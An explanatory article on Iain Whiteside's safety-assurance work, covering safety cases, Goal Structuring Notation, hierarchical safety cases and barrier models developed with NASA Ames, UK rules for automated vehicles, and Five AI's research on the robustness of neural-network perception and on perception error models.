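# Iain Whiteside on safety cases and assurance for machine-learning systems

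## Whiteside's career and what a safety case is

Iain Whiteside is a computer scientist who works on safety assurance, the practice of showing that a system is safe enough to use, with arguments and evidence that other people can check. Whiteside began in formal proof, where a computer program checks every step of a mathematical argument. Work on aviation safety followed, with researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and Whiteside then joined the British self-driving company Five AI. Much of Whiteside's later work concerns safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

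Engineers wrote safety cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants long before anyone wrote one for a self-driving car. Machine learning makes safety cases harder to write. For an ordinary braking system, engineers specify in writing what each part must do, and testers check the part against that specification. In Building Better Systems' *The Twists and Turns of Validating Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, the second half of a podcast interview, Whiteside explained that deep learning leaves engineers without such a specification. The requirement for a neural network that processes images of the road is roughly to detect every car in the scene, and engineers express it only indirectly, through labelled example images and a formula that scores mistakes.

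### From formal proof to self-driving cars

Whiteside completed a PhD at the University of Edinburgh in 2013 with a thesis titled *Refactoring proofs*. People who use a proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Coq, write a proof as a script, and the program accepts it only if every step follows. Changing a definition in a long script can break proofs far from it, and long computer programs have the same problem. Programmers refactor code, meaning they reorganise it without changing what it does. Whiteside, Aspinall and colleagues (2011) applied this idea to proofs in *Towards formal proof script refactoring*. They designed a simplified proof language, defined several refactorings for it and proved each one correct. A paper from the thesis won a best paper award in 2012, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Proof Engineering* page.

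The same page mentions Ewen Denney's idea of a "hiproof", a proof organized as a hierarchy so that readers can navigate it. Denney and Ganesh Pai, both at NASA Ames, later worked with Whiteside on safety cases. The computer science bibliography dblp lists five papers by the three of them between 2013 and 2019, first on safety arguments whose parts can be collapsed into single boxes and later on models of the barriers that stop accidents. It also lists two 2014 papers on reusable proof strategies, which Whiteside wrote with Leo Freitas and colleagues while at Newcastle University. The 2015 paper with Denney and Pai still gives Newcastle as Whiteside's affiliation.

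By 2020 Whiteside was at Five AI, and that year published a paper with three co-authors on PaRoT, a framework for training neural networks to withstand small changes to their inputs. In February 2022 the hosts of Building Better Systems introduced Whiteside as the company's principal scientist and director of assurance in *Autonomous Driving*, the first half of the interview. Whiteside told them that the PhD still shaped the work. Users of a proof assistant start from low-level axioms and build layers on top until they no longer need to look at the axioms, and the Five AI team hoped to do the same for formal rules of the road. Bosch bought the company later in 2022, and it is now part of Bosch Mobility.

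Whiteside's dblp entry, which runs to June 2025, lists one paper on machine learning and nothing after 2020. The podcast interview, which is about cars, is the fullest statement in Whiteside's own words. Whiteside does not appear to have published an essay or given a public interview on the safety of AI in general, and no later job has been found. Any view attributed to Whiteside on, say, language models is therefore inferred from the work on aircraft and cars.

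### Claims, reasoning, evidence and context

On the podcast, Whiteside described a safety case as an argument that the whole system is safe because enough mitigations and barriers stand between a single failure and an accident. The written argument has four parts. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the vehicle stops for pedestrians on this route". Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record. A reasoning step explains why the lower claims together are enough to justify the one above. Context defines the claim's terms and scope, such as what counts as stopping and which vehicle and route the claim covers.

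The argument is the part of a safety case that people most easily leave out. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a study the engineering consultancy led for the UK Department for Transport, points out that without an argument, a safety case is a set of unconnected documents, and a reader cannot tell where evidence is missing.

Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, is a diagram language for these arguments. Claims (called "goals") go in rectangles, reasoning steps ("strategies") in parallelograms, evidence ("solutions") in circles, and context in boxes with rounded ends. Solid arrows run down from each claim to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows run sideways to the context. The reader starts with the overall safety claim at the top and follows the arrows down each branch to the evidence. A small diamond under a claim marks a branch the writer has not finished.

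GSN looks like a proof tree, but its boxes contain ordinary English. Software can check that the diagram is well formed, while a human reviewer has to judge whether the lower claims establish the upper one. This reliance on human judgment distinguishes a safety case from everything in Whiteside's thesis.

A worked example brings out the difficulty. In MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), a white paper from a consortium that writes guidelines for vehicle software, the top claim is that people have taken all appropriate measures to prevent a personal transport service from causing harm. Context boxes define the appropriate measures, the intended use, the foreseeable misuse, the intended users and the roads. The strategy is to argue over the parties to the service, which gives three lower claims, about the people in the vehicle, the road network with its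 supporting services, and the vehicle itself. MISRA then warns that all three can hold while the top claim fails. The parts may interact in ways nobody foresaw, or one organisation may rely on a false assumption about another's work, and no organisation has the job of checking. (Whiteside is not among the white paper's contributors.)

### One argument from the StreetWise trials

Five AI led StreetWise, a government-funded project to develop a shared self-driving service for commuters, and tested its cars on public roads in the London boroughs of Bromley and Croydon. The transport research company TRL, with support from Five AI, wrote *StreetWise* (2019), an abridged version of the safety case for the public. The full safety case was a separate, regularly updated document. The abridged version names no individuals, so it doesn't show whether Whiteside worked on the safety case.

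The cars were modified Ford Mondeo hybrids. They drove a loop between Croydon and Bromley, about seven miles each way, on roads with speed limits of 30 mph or less. The route and speed limits were part of the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a self-driving system is meant to work. A safety driver sat at the wheel and a test engineer sat in the passenger seat.

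TRL wrote the document in prose, without GSN. The table below arranges one strand of it as a GSN argument. The evidence is TRL's, but the wording and order of the claims are a reconstruction.

| Element | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Top claim | The risk from the automated system failing, or meeting conditions outside its design domain, is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Context | The Croydon–Bromley route; the modified Mondeos; a safety driver always in the vehicle |
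| Reasoning step | Argue that the safety driver takes over whenever the automation cannot cope |
| Claim A | The driver is able to take control. Evidence: several override methods; standard controls and the normal field of view |
| Claim B | The driver notices in time. Evidence: training in hazard identification; a test engineer who monitors the system and tells the driver to take over |
| Claim C | The driver is fit for the task. Evidence: selection criteria, training and refresher courses, limits on driving time, checks on performance and workload |

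"As low as reasonably practicable" is a standard phrase in British safety law. It means an organisation must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

Claim B looks the weakest. TRL calls the safety driver the primary mitigation for the risks of automated driving, but also lists driver impairment or distraction among the trial's key risks. Someone watching a system that rarely fails may well stop paying close attention. The public version shows that Five AI had procedures for its drivers, which gives the claim some support. It doesn't report how quickly drivers took over or how often they failed to do so in time, which is the evidence needed to settle the matter.

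The argument also depends entirely on the driver, because without one the reasoning step and all the evidence under it no longer apply. Other parts of the document cover the automation, including simulation of software updates and tests of each new feature at Millbrook Proving Ground before it went on the road. But a safe trial with a driver does not establish that the car would be safe without one. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), guidance for people who review trials at British test sites, has separate chapters on the operational safety case, which covers measures such as a safety driver, and the system safety case, which covers the automated system itself. Zenzic also cautions against treating the guidance as a solution for commercial deployment.

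### Why regulators ask for safety cases

Ordinary cars go through type approval. The authorities test a sample vehicle against fixed standards for brakes, steering, emissions and so on, and if it passes, the manufacturer may sell cars of that design. Fixed tests suit a stable technology, but HORIBA MIRA advised against making them the main route to approval for automated vehicles, because the technology is changing quickly and the industry has no agreed method of showing that it is safe. With a safety case, the developer chooses how to show that the vehicle is safe and has to justify that choice.

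A company would have to drive its cars a very long way to show by mileage alone that they are safe. *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019), which Five AI published but Whiteside did not co-write, uses British figures for 2016, when police recorded one serious injury for every 12.6 million miles. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if a car drives *n* miles without an event, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A car would therefore need to drive some 38 million miles without a serious injury to show that it matches the 2016 figure. It would need more miles to show the same for deaths, which are rarer, or to show that it is better than a human driver. If engineers change the software, the count in principle begins again. Koopman and colleagues put the requirement at billions of miles for each build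 of hardware and software, and Whiteside, speaking to Building Better Systems, put it at tens of billions.

Developers have to combine road miles with simulation, track tests and analysis, and a regulator needs to know how the results fit together and how much risk remains. Whiteside remarked on the podcast that the safest autonomous car would never leave its parking space, and acknowledged that the safety industry accepts some risk.

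The company seeking approval writes its own safety case, which is awkward for a regulator. As a check, HORIBA MIRA proposed that regulators test vehicles independently, audit the company's safety management and have the power to call for any part of the full case.

### The study for the Department for Transport and the British rules

HORIBA MIRA carried out the study with the University of York, TRL and Five, finished it in July 2022 and published it in 2023. Whiteside is the only person listed for Five, though the list does not show who wrote which part. The study covers driverless electric pods and shuttles that carry up to 16 passengers at up to 20 mph, and discusses how its proposals might extend to faster vehicles.

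Its main recommendation is that the manufacturer submit a safety case report on the vehicle and the operator submit one on the deployment. Each report would summarize a longer case that the company keeps up to date, and using GSN would be optional. The split reflects a distinction between the operational design domain, which describes what the designers intended, and a "target operating domain", which describes the actual streets. A company that had tested a shuttle in Greenwich and Coventry could not win approval for a route in Milton Keynes where the shuttle had never run.

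For components that use machine learning, HORIBA MIRA added further objectives, drawn from existing guidance called AMLAS. The developer would turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the network, with figures for how reliably it must recognise objects and how accurately it must locate them. The training data would have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and the final verification data would have to come from a separate process. The developer would continue monitoring on the road. If a change to the network significantly affected safety, the developer would treat the result as a new component and show again that it met the objectives.

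These objectives specify what a company should demonstrate, but HORIBA MIRA decided against a single numerical threshold for acceptable risk. It would let manufacturers argue from several benchmarks, including an average driver or a "competent and careful" one. Testing would yield a conclusion with some level of statistical confidence, and policymakers would decide whether that was enough.

The department did not adopt the study's advice as policy. Parliament has since passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles and takes careful and competent human drivers as the minimum standard. The UK Government began gathering views on the principles in 2025 with its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. A second call for evidence, on the whole regulatory framework, has also closed, and the law firm Stewarts expects the responses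 to inform secondary legislation and guidance. In 2026, some of the detailed rules under the Act are still missing, and it is not yet clear whether they will require the two reports that HORIBA MIRA proposed. Trials run under older arrangements, mainly the Department for Transport's code of practice and PAS 1881, a British Standards Institution specification on operational safety.

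## Hierarchical arguments and barrier models in the work with NASA Ames

Safety cases for real systems get very long. In *Hierarchical Safety Cases*, Denney and Whiteside (2012) noted that the safety case for a medium-sized oil or gas platform in the North Sea is typically 490 to 660 pages long. A preliminary safety case for tracking aircraft on the ground at airports took about 200 pages, and longer versions were to follow. A reviewer checking a detail on page 150 can easily lose sight of why it matters to the safety of the whole system.

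Whiteside worked on this problem as an intern at NASA Ames, while still at the University of Edinburgh. The solution came from Denney's hiproofs, whose steps sit in nested boxes that a reader can open or close. In a hierarchical safety case, or hicase, the writer similarly folds part of a safety argument into a single node, which the reader can unfold.

### How folding works

In *Formal Foundations for Hierarchical Safety Cases* (2015), Denney, Pai and Whiteside first define an ordinary "flat" safety case as a triple ⟨N, l, →⟩. N is the set of nodes in the diagram, and l labels each node as a goal, a strategy, evidence, an assumption, a justification or context. The arrows → run from each node to whatever supports or explains it, and they form a tree, so there are no loops and no node has two parents.

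The root must be a goal, and arrows can leave only goals and strategies. A goal can't point directly to another goal, so the writer has to connect them with a strategy. A strategy can't point to evidence or to another strategy. Denney and colleagues deliberately made these rules stricter than the GSN standard.

A hicase is a tuple ⟨N, l, →, ≤⟩. Only the relation ≤ is new, and a < b means that node a is inside node b. Folds can contain other folds but can't partly overlap. An arrow from outside stops at the edge of a fold, while an arrow to something below the fold starts from a node inside it. These conventions preserve the points where the contents connect to the rest of the argument, and software needs this information to unfold the node.

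The "skeleton" operation unfolds a hicase completely. It deletes the folds, keeps the ordinary nodes, and redirects each arrow that stopped at a fold to the top node inside it. Denney and colleagues prove that the result is always a well-formed flat safety case. They also prove that adding a fold to a hicase doesn't change its skeleton, so folding never adds, removes or reconnects any part of the underlying argument. Finally, they show that a partly folded diagram, with any mixture of open and closed folds, still obeys the rules for a flat safety case.

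### The drone example

The paper's example comes from a NASA science mission that flew drones in the Arctic. Aviation rules expect pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, but a drone has no pilot on board. *Assuring Ground-Based Detect and Avoid for UAS Operations*, by Denney, Pai and colleagues, describes the substitute, a radar on the ground.

The fragment in the 2015 paper has 45 nodes. Its top goal is that the radar-based system acceptably avoids intruding aircraft while the drone flies along a transit corridor. One strategy divides this goal between the crew's procedures and the technical equipment. Denney and colleagues then use all three kinds of fold.

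| Folded node | What goes inside | Example from the drone argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | A goal and the argument below it | The entire branch on the crew's procedures |
| Strategy | One or more linked strategies that leave goals still to support, or a branch with unfinished work | A chain of reasoning about avoidance procedures, which leads to two further goals |
| Evidence | A finished branch with nothing left to support | Procedures that let the drone enter or leave the corridor only when the radar shows no intruder |

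Once every fold is closed, six nodes remain: the top goal, its strategy, two context nodes and the two folded branches.

The contents of a fold determine its type, which gives some protection against a misleading diagram. AdvoCATE, the NASA Ames toolset in which the team implemented hicases, folds the branch on sharing information with other airspace users as a strategy because the branch contains an unfinished strategy. A writer therefore can't present it as evidence. A fold also counts as unfinished if anything inside it is unfinished.

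Assumptions are not treated this way. The drone argument assumes that the radar reliably detects and tracks intruders, but the six-node version hides that assumption. Denney and Whiteside considered leaving assumptions and context outside the folds, but decided that this would clutter the diagram too much. This seems the wrong choice for a reviewer in a hurry, because an argument's flaws are often in its assumptions.

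### What the proofs guarantee

The theorems concern the structure of an argument. They guarantee that folding keeps the diagram well formed and that the original can always be recovered. They would still hold if someone replaced the radar's test results with a blank page. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai acknowledge that their mathematics puts essentially no constraints on what the nodes contain, and contrast it with other researchers' attempts to write the claims in formal logic.

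The proofs also cover only the definitions, not the program code. Denney and colleagues describe AdvoCATE's implementation as closely matching the definitions, which is weaker than a proof about the code. The paper calls a safety case "fully developed" if every goal leads to some evidence, and adds that this is equivalent to every path ending in evidence. The two conditions are not quite equivalent, because a goal with one finished strategy and one empty strategy meets the first but not the second. Formal work is supposed to catch such slips, though this one has little practical effect because the tool separately records which nodes are unfinished.

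Denney and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that folding makes a safety case easier to read. The reduction from 45 nodes to six measures the size of the diagram rather than how well reviewers understand the argument, and the paper reports no trial in which reviewers used both versions. A good trial would compare how many planted errors reviewers found with and without folds. Denney and colleagues also say that reviewers must still read the entire safety case, so folding may help them find their way around faster but doesn't reduce what they have to check.

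Folds could hide mistakes. In an example from 2012, Denney and Whiteside folded away goals that a developer considered unimportant, including one that part of the autopilot software had been properly initialised. An initialisation error can make an aircraft crash. Folding such a goal is harmless if someone has already checked it, but the diagram looks the same if nobody has.

### Doubts about safety cases, and what AdvoCATE automates

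Critics have doubted the safety-case method itself. Denney and colleagues argue that it needs a theoretical foundation, and cite Wassyng and colleagues, who asked in the title of a 2011 paper whether there was a case against safety cases. Critics also complain that nobody has a sound way to measure how good a safety case is, and that a safety case can turn into paperwork that has little to do with the real system. The best-known example of this is the RAF Nimrod that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

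AdvoCATE is partly a response to these problems. Denney and Pai wanted software to take over the mechanical work of writing a safety case and keeping it up to date. The tool can fill in a standard argument pattern from a table of hazards or requirements, and update it when the table changes. It can send a claim about flight software to AutoCert, a program that checks code mathematically, and turn the resulting proof into a branch of the argument. Users can search for every claim that refers to a regulation, generate reports, and compute figures such as the share of unfinished goals.

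It can also check an argument for gaps. Denney and Pai checked whether every goal in part of the safety case for Swift, a NASA drone, led to evidence. Some goals did not, and the tool listed them.

This is a good answer to clerical failures. An out-of-date requirement or a forgotten branch is easy to miss in a document of several hundred pages, but software finds it reliably. It answers the other criticisms less well. Denney and Pai concede that the tool's metrics don't directly solve the measurement problem, and they present the savings in time and errors as a hypothesis. Automation may even make one problem worse, since a tool that builds arguments from a hazard table will produce a large, well-formed argument even if the table omits the most important hazard.

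Whiteside's contribution to AdvoCATE was limited. The folding feature came out of the internship, and Whiteside later co-wrote papers on the barrier models described below. Denney and Pai developed the argument patterns, and they built the search functions with another colleague.

The tool has since grown into a broader system for managing safety information. *Developing Safety and Mission Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (Denney, June 2024) lists hazard logs, requirements, evidence management and safety indicators alongside arguments and barrier models. Evidence can now include data collected while a system is running. Denney and Pai presented a similar list in 2017 that included hierarchical restructuring, which the 2024 slides don't mention. Its absence from the slides is only weak evidence that the tool no longer has the feature. Barrier models are prominent in both presentations.

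### Bow-ties and safety architectures

A GSN argument gives reasons for believing that a system is safe, but it doesn't quantify the remaining risk. The NASA team used bow-tie diagrams for that. A bow-tie shows one hazardous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The paths between them contain barriers, which are technical or procedural measures that stop a cause from leading to the event or limit the harm afterwards. *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case* (2022) mentions earlier work by Clothier and colleagues, who used bow-ties to support safety cases for drone flights in civil airspace.

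*Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, by Denney, Pai and Whiteside, applies barrier models to a NASA trial of several small drones. The drones shared airspace with ordinary aircraft, and some flew beyond their pilots' sight over sparsely populated land. In one bow-tie diagram, the central event is that a drone and a crewed aircraft get too close. One cause is that the aircraft has entered the drones' operating area, and the worst consequence is a mid-air collision. Barriers on the left of the diagram include avoidance manoeuvres, an independent means of aborting the flight, and emergency procedures. Each barrier consists of smaller measures called controls. For example, the emergency procedures include notifying air traffic control and broadcasting a warning on a shared radio frequency.

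A real operation needs many bow-ties, and they overlap. An aircraft entering the operating area is a cause in the diagram just described and the central event in another. If engineers draw the two separately, they may change a barrier in one and forget to change it in the other. They may also underestimate the risk, because a single diagram can show only some of the ways an event can happen.

The team solved this by putting every event, barrier and control in a shared list and connecting them in one graph for each hazard, rather than drawing each bow-tie separately. Each graph is directed from causes to consequences and has no loops. The shared list and the graphs make up a safety architecture. To get a bow-tie, the user picks an event, and the software displays everything back to the preceding events and forward to the next ones. An event is a cause or a consequence only in relation to the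 event the user has picked.

Because all the diagrams come from one model, AdvoCATE can make a change everywhere at once. Denney and colleagues compare this to refactoring a program, which was also the idea behind Whiteside's thesis. In one example, they split the loss of safe separation into two successive events, a drone getting closer than it should and then a near miss. AdvoCATE warned that there was no barrier between the two events, a gap that an automatic collision-avoidance system on the drone would fill. It also warns when the same control appears twice on one path, since a measure that has already failed offers little protection the second time.

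### Calculating the remaining risk

Engineers assign a probability to each threat and to the failure of each barrier. A threat leads to the central event only if every barrier on its path fails. If the failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(path) = P(threat) × P(barrier 1 fails) × P(barrier 2 fails) × …

Several paths may lead to the same event. The software then adds their probabilities and subtracts the overlap, so that it doesn't count the same occasion twice. For two paths A and B:

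P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The result passes along the graph from causes to consequences. In *Technology and Tool Development to Support Safety and Mission Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2017) define the remaining risk of a consequence as its probability multiplied by its severity.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that an aircraft leaves a nearby airfield and heads towards the drones once in every 100 flight hours. An observer on the ground misses 1 in 10 of these aircraft, and a radar misses 1 in 100. Either could give a warning in time. If their failures are independent, an aircraft arrives unnoticed 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/100 times per flight hour, or once in every 100,000 flight hours.

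Now suppose that testers measured the radar on ordinary approaches, which the observer also sees. The approaches that the observer misses may be different, because some of those aircraft may be flying low behind a ridge, where the radar can't detect them either. If the radar misses half of the aircraft that the observer misses, the rate becomes 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/2, or once in 2,000 hours. The risk is 50 times higher, although the observer is no worse and the radar would still pass the original test.

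Safety engineers know this problem well. Rushby, in *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence*, points out that engineers can't find the reliability of a system with redundant software channels by simply multiplying the reliabilities of the channels. Studies have found that failures may coincide even when the designers deliberately made the channels different, because some situations are hard for any design. Rushby cites a model by Littlewood and Miller, in which the probability that both channels fail is

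p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the average failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B describe how difficult a situation is for each channel. The covariance is positive when the same situations tend to be hard for both.

Denney's slides state that AdvoCATE's risk figures assume that barriers and controls fail independently, that threats are independent of one another, and that a threat with no barrier always leads to the event. The last assumption is cautious, since some threats wouldn't lead to the event even without a barrier. Assuming that threats are independent matters little when they are rare. Assuming that barriers fail independently is dangerous, because it can make a system look far safer than it is. The warning about repeated controls helps only when the model includes the connection between barriers, so it doesn't help with a ridge that blocks both the observer's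 view and the radar, because the ridge isn't in the model.

### From the model to the argument

The assumptions and numbers therefore need justification, which the GSN argument provides. According to *Perspectives on Applying the Safety Case Approach*, the abstract of a talk about AdvoCATE, the arguments provide a qualitative justification and the safety architecture a quantitative basis for assessing risk. AdvoCATE links the two, so a reader can go from a barrier in the model to the reasons for relying on it.

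Denney and Pai's 2017 slides arrange the claims in five tiers: the operation as a whole, the range of risks for each hazard, individual risks, barriers, and controls. One claim at the barrier level is that ground-based surveillance can adequately detect and track intruders. The supporting argument covers radar tracking, the blind zone directly above the radar, and the display that the safety staff watch, including its calibration and the checks before each flight. The slides list independence among the qualities to argue for in each of the top four tiers. In the example of the observer and the radar, the argument would need evidence about the aircraft that the observer misses, and a good average score for each barrier would not be enough.

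The US Federal Aviation Administration approved the drone flights on the basis of the safety case. Denney and colleagues believe this was the first US approval for several small drones to fly beyond their pilots' sight in shared airspace over populated land. They report that the regulators wanted an overview of the barriers and how much they would reduce the risk, and sometimes asked for details of a particular barrier, such as the radar. The approval is good evidence that the method can satisfy a demanding regulator, but much weaker evidence that the risk figures were right, because a flight trial is far too short to confirm a rate as low as one event in 100,000 hours.

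## Evidence about neural-network perception in the work at Five AI

A barrier model needs a failure probability for every barrier. In a self-driving car, many barriers depend on perception, which turns sensor data into a description of the road scene, and Five AI used neural networks for much of this work. *PaRoT* (Ayers, Eiras and colleagues, 2020), with Whiteside as fourth author, starts from the problem that engineers have no written specification to check a network against, only its training data. Whiteside later described the same problem on the podcast.

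An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. Engineers can add such images to the training data and retrain the network, but they then find new ones, a process Ayers and colleagues compare to whack-a-mole. PaRoT instead uses robust training, which builds resistance to small changes into the training itself. It can also prove, for some images, that no small change will alter the network's answer.

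### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss L, a number that measures how far the output N(x) is from the correct label y. Robust training considers every input near x and takes the worst:

L_worst(x, y) = max L(N(x′), y), over all x′ within ε of x

For an image, "within ε" means no pixel changes by more than ε. There are far too many such images to test one by one. PaRoT therefore uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis in which the computer works with a simple shape that encloses all the possible values. The simplest shape is a box, with a centre and a half-width for each number. PaRoT passes the box through the network layer by layer, and each new box must enclose every output the layer could produce from the values in the previous box.

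For example, a neuron might compute max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1), where x₁ is 0.5, x₂ is 0.3, and each may vary by up to 0.1 in either direction. At the original inputs, the sum inside the brackets is 0.2. Changes to x₁ can move the sum by up to 0.2 and changes to x₂ by up to 0.3, so the sum lies between −0.3 and 0.7. The neuron replaces negative values with zero, so its output lies between 0 and 0.7. This calculation covers all the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

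Boxes lose information when neurons share inputs. If a second neuron computes the same thing and the next layer subtracts one output from the other, the true result is always zero. Box arithmetic treats the two outputs as unrelated and gives a range from −0.7 to 0.7. A zonotope, a shape whose sides can slope, tracks how each value depends on the original inputs, so most of the difference cancels. PaRoT's hybrid of the two shapes gives a range from −0.21 to 0.21 here. The hybrid takes more computation than a box, and for the single neuron it is also less exact, because its sloping sides include some negative outputs that the neuron can't produce.

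At the end of the network, PaRoT draws a box around all the possible outputs and picks the corner farthest from the correct answer. Training then minimises a combined loss:

L_combined = L(N(x), y) + λ × L(worst corner, y) + ξ

The loss on the original image keeps the network accurate, and the loss at the worst corner penalises large or badly placed boxes. The factor λ (0.1 in the main experiments) sets the balance between them, and ξ is a standard penalty on large weights.

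Most of this method came from DiffAI, an earlier system by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev. DiffAI required users to rewrite their networks in its own format, and PaRoT removed that step. TensorFlow, a machine-learning platform, stores a network as a graph of operations such as matrix multiplication. PaRoT traces the graph back from output to input and, for each operation, builds a counterpart that works on boxes or hybrid zonotopes. The counterparts share the original network's weights. An engineer can load an existing model and continue training it with a few extra lines of code, as long as PaRoT has a counterpart for every operation the model uses.

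### Results on digits and photographs

To test this, Ayers and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, first in the ordinary way and then for another 100 passes through the data with PaRoT's boxes. They measured the network's error on unaltered images, its error under an attack that searches for the most damaging small change, and the share of images that PaRoT could not certify as safe from such changes.

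| | Original network | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary error | 1.70% | 2.88% |
| Error under attack | 2.30% | 1.47% |
| Images not certified safe | 100% | 14.8% |

The 100% is an upper bound on the share of digits on which an attacker could fool the original network. The enclosing shapes grow from layer to layer, and in a network with ordinary training they become so large that they include wrong answers for every image, whether or not any real input produces one. An image may therefore be safe even when the proof fails, whereas a successful attack proves that it is vulnerable. The true share of vulnerable images was between 2.30% and 100% before retraining, and at most 14.8% afterwards.

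The 1.47% error under attack is odd because it is lower than the ordinary error. An attacker is free to leave an image alone, so a well-run attack should not reduce error. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If someone swapped the two retraining figures by mistake, then ordinary error fell and error under attack rose, which is the opposite of what the paper reports. The paper's larger set of experiments gives some reason to doubt the reported drop, because robust training did not reduce error under attack on any of the six network designs for digits. It did increase the number of images for which engineers had a proof.

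Training with hybrid zonotopes, the more precise shape, also did worse than expected. On four of the six designs, it left between 72% and 92% of digits uncertified, compared with between 12% and 14% for training with boxes. Ayers and colleagues left the cause for later study.

Results were much weaker on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cars and birds. After training with boxes, the networks misclassified between 34% and 50% of the photographs, and PaRoT failed to certify between 70% and 100%. The permitted change was only about two steps on the 0–255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file. Ayers and colleagues acknowledged that a rival method, MixTrain, did better. Five AI's traffic-light detector appears in the paper only as an illustration, with one image that PaRoT altered to fool it. The paper mentions robust training of the detector but doesn't give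 its error rate or the share of images certified.

PaRoT seems to have had little further effect at Five AI. Ayers and colleagues released the code on GitHub, where the project has two commits and no packaged releases. Hawasly, who co-wrote PaRoT, later wrote *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) with Sadeghi and colleagues. This overview of the company's research cites PaRoT once, as a possible way to improve a network that helps plan the car's path.

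Certified robustness still has two of the problems that PaRoT faced. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, report that formal proofs do not scale to the networks in many industrial applications, and that the usual definition of a small change is mathematically convenient but can fail to reflect the changes that matter for safety. If a handwritten digit moves one pixel to the left, many pixels along its edges change by far more than the 0.1 that Ayers and colleagues allowed, so a certificate for the original image doesn't cover the shifted one, although a person would read the same digit. Verification software may have become fast enough by late 2026 to ease the scaling problem, but faster software would not fix a poorly chosen definition of a small change.

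### Copying the mistakes of a perception system

A proof about one image also can't show whether a missed car leads to a crash. That depends on how long the perception system keeps missing it and what the planner, the software that chooses the self-driving car's path, does in the meantime. Five AI studied this with perception error models, which are statistical models that stand in for a perception system in simulation, reproduce its mistakes, and need little compute.

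In *Performance Testing for Robotic Systems*, a patent application from the company, Redford, Walker and colleagues (2022) explain why they wanted an alternative to road tests and photorealistic simulation. Road tests take too many miles, and engineers would need to drive more after every change to the perception software. In photorealistic simulation, neural networks react to tiny differences between rendered and real images, radar is very hard to simulate, and the simulator would at best run in real time.

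An error model needs no images. The simulator already knows where every object is, so the model takes this true description t, together with conditions c such as rain or how much of an object is hidden, and draws a perception output e at random from the distribution

p(e | t, c)

Engineers estimate the distribution by comparing the real system's outputs with ground truth. The distribution might specify that the system misses a half-hidden cyclist at 40 metres in 30% of frames. If the simulated car does something unsafe, engineers can rerun the scene with perfect perception to see whether the perception errors caused it.

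In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) at Five tested a stand-in for a real detector in the driving simulator Carla. In one scene, the car follows a vehicle that suddenly changes lane and reveals a parked car ahead. With a real detector for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, the car braked at full force 13.5 seconds into the scene. The stand-in gave the same result. With perfect perception, the car used less than a tenth of its braking power, and random errors in the positions of objects raised this only to 38%. Missed detections caused the late, hard braking, so a stand-in has to miss objects when the real detector would.

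A second test used a different lidar detector and a much wider range of city and motorway driving.

| | Real detector | Stand-in | Perfect perception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Median time between collisions | 41 seconds | 63 seconds | 471 seconds |
| Average share of route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |

The car had about as many collisions with the stand-in as with the real detector, and a test with perfect perception would have missed most of them. But the median time between collisions was about 50% longer with the stand-in, which made the car look somewhat safer than it was. The stand-in also can't produce false detections. The real detector sometimes reported street furniture as an obstacle, which disrupted the planner, so the car completed less of some routes. In the braking scene, the stand-in made simulation about 20 times faster. However,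 Sadeghi and colleagues ran the detector on an ordinary processor, and the gain would be smaller on the graphics chips that detectors normally use.

Both tests used simulated lidar and simple planners. They measure how well the stand-in copies a detector in the Carla simulator, and can't be used to estimate how often Five's car would have crashed in London.

In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, two other researchers, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), trained an error model using 37,498 labelled obstacles from road photographs and applied it to automatic braking. To illustrate how rare crashes could be, they describe a detector that misses an obstacle in 1% of frames and must miss it 20 times in a row to cause a crash. This gives a probability of 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰. The calculation wrongly treats the misses as independent, like multiplying the failure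 rates of barriers that fail together. Low sun that hides a car in one frame will usually hide it in the next. If the first miss guaranteed the other 19, the probability would be one in 100.

Innes and Ramamoorthy's model captures some of this by making the chance of a miss depend on an obstacle's position and type and on how much of it is hidden. They acknowledge that the model leaves out the weather, the time of day, reflections from the road and all false detections. Their best estimate of the crash probability in the simulated scene was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. No real braking system is that reliable, so the figure is best read as a property of the model.

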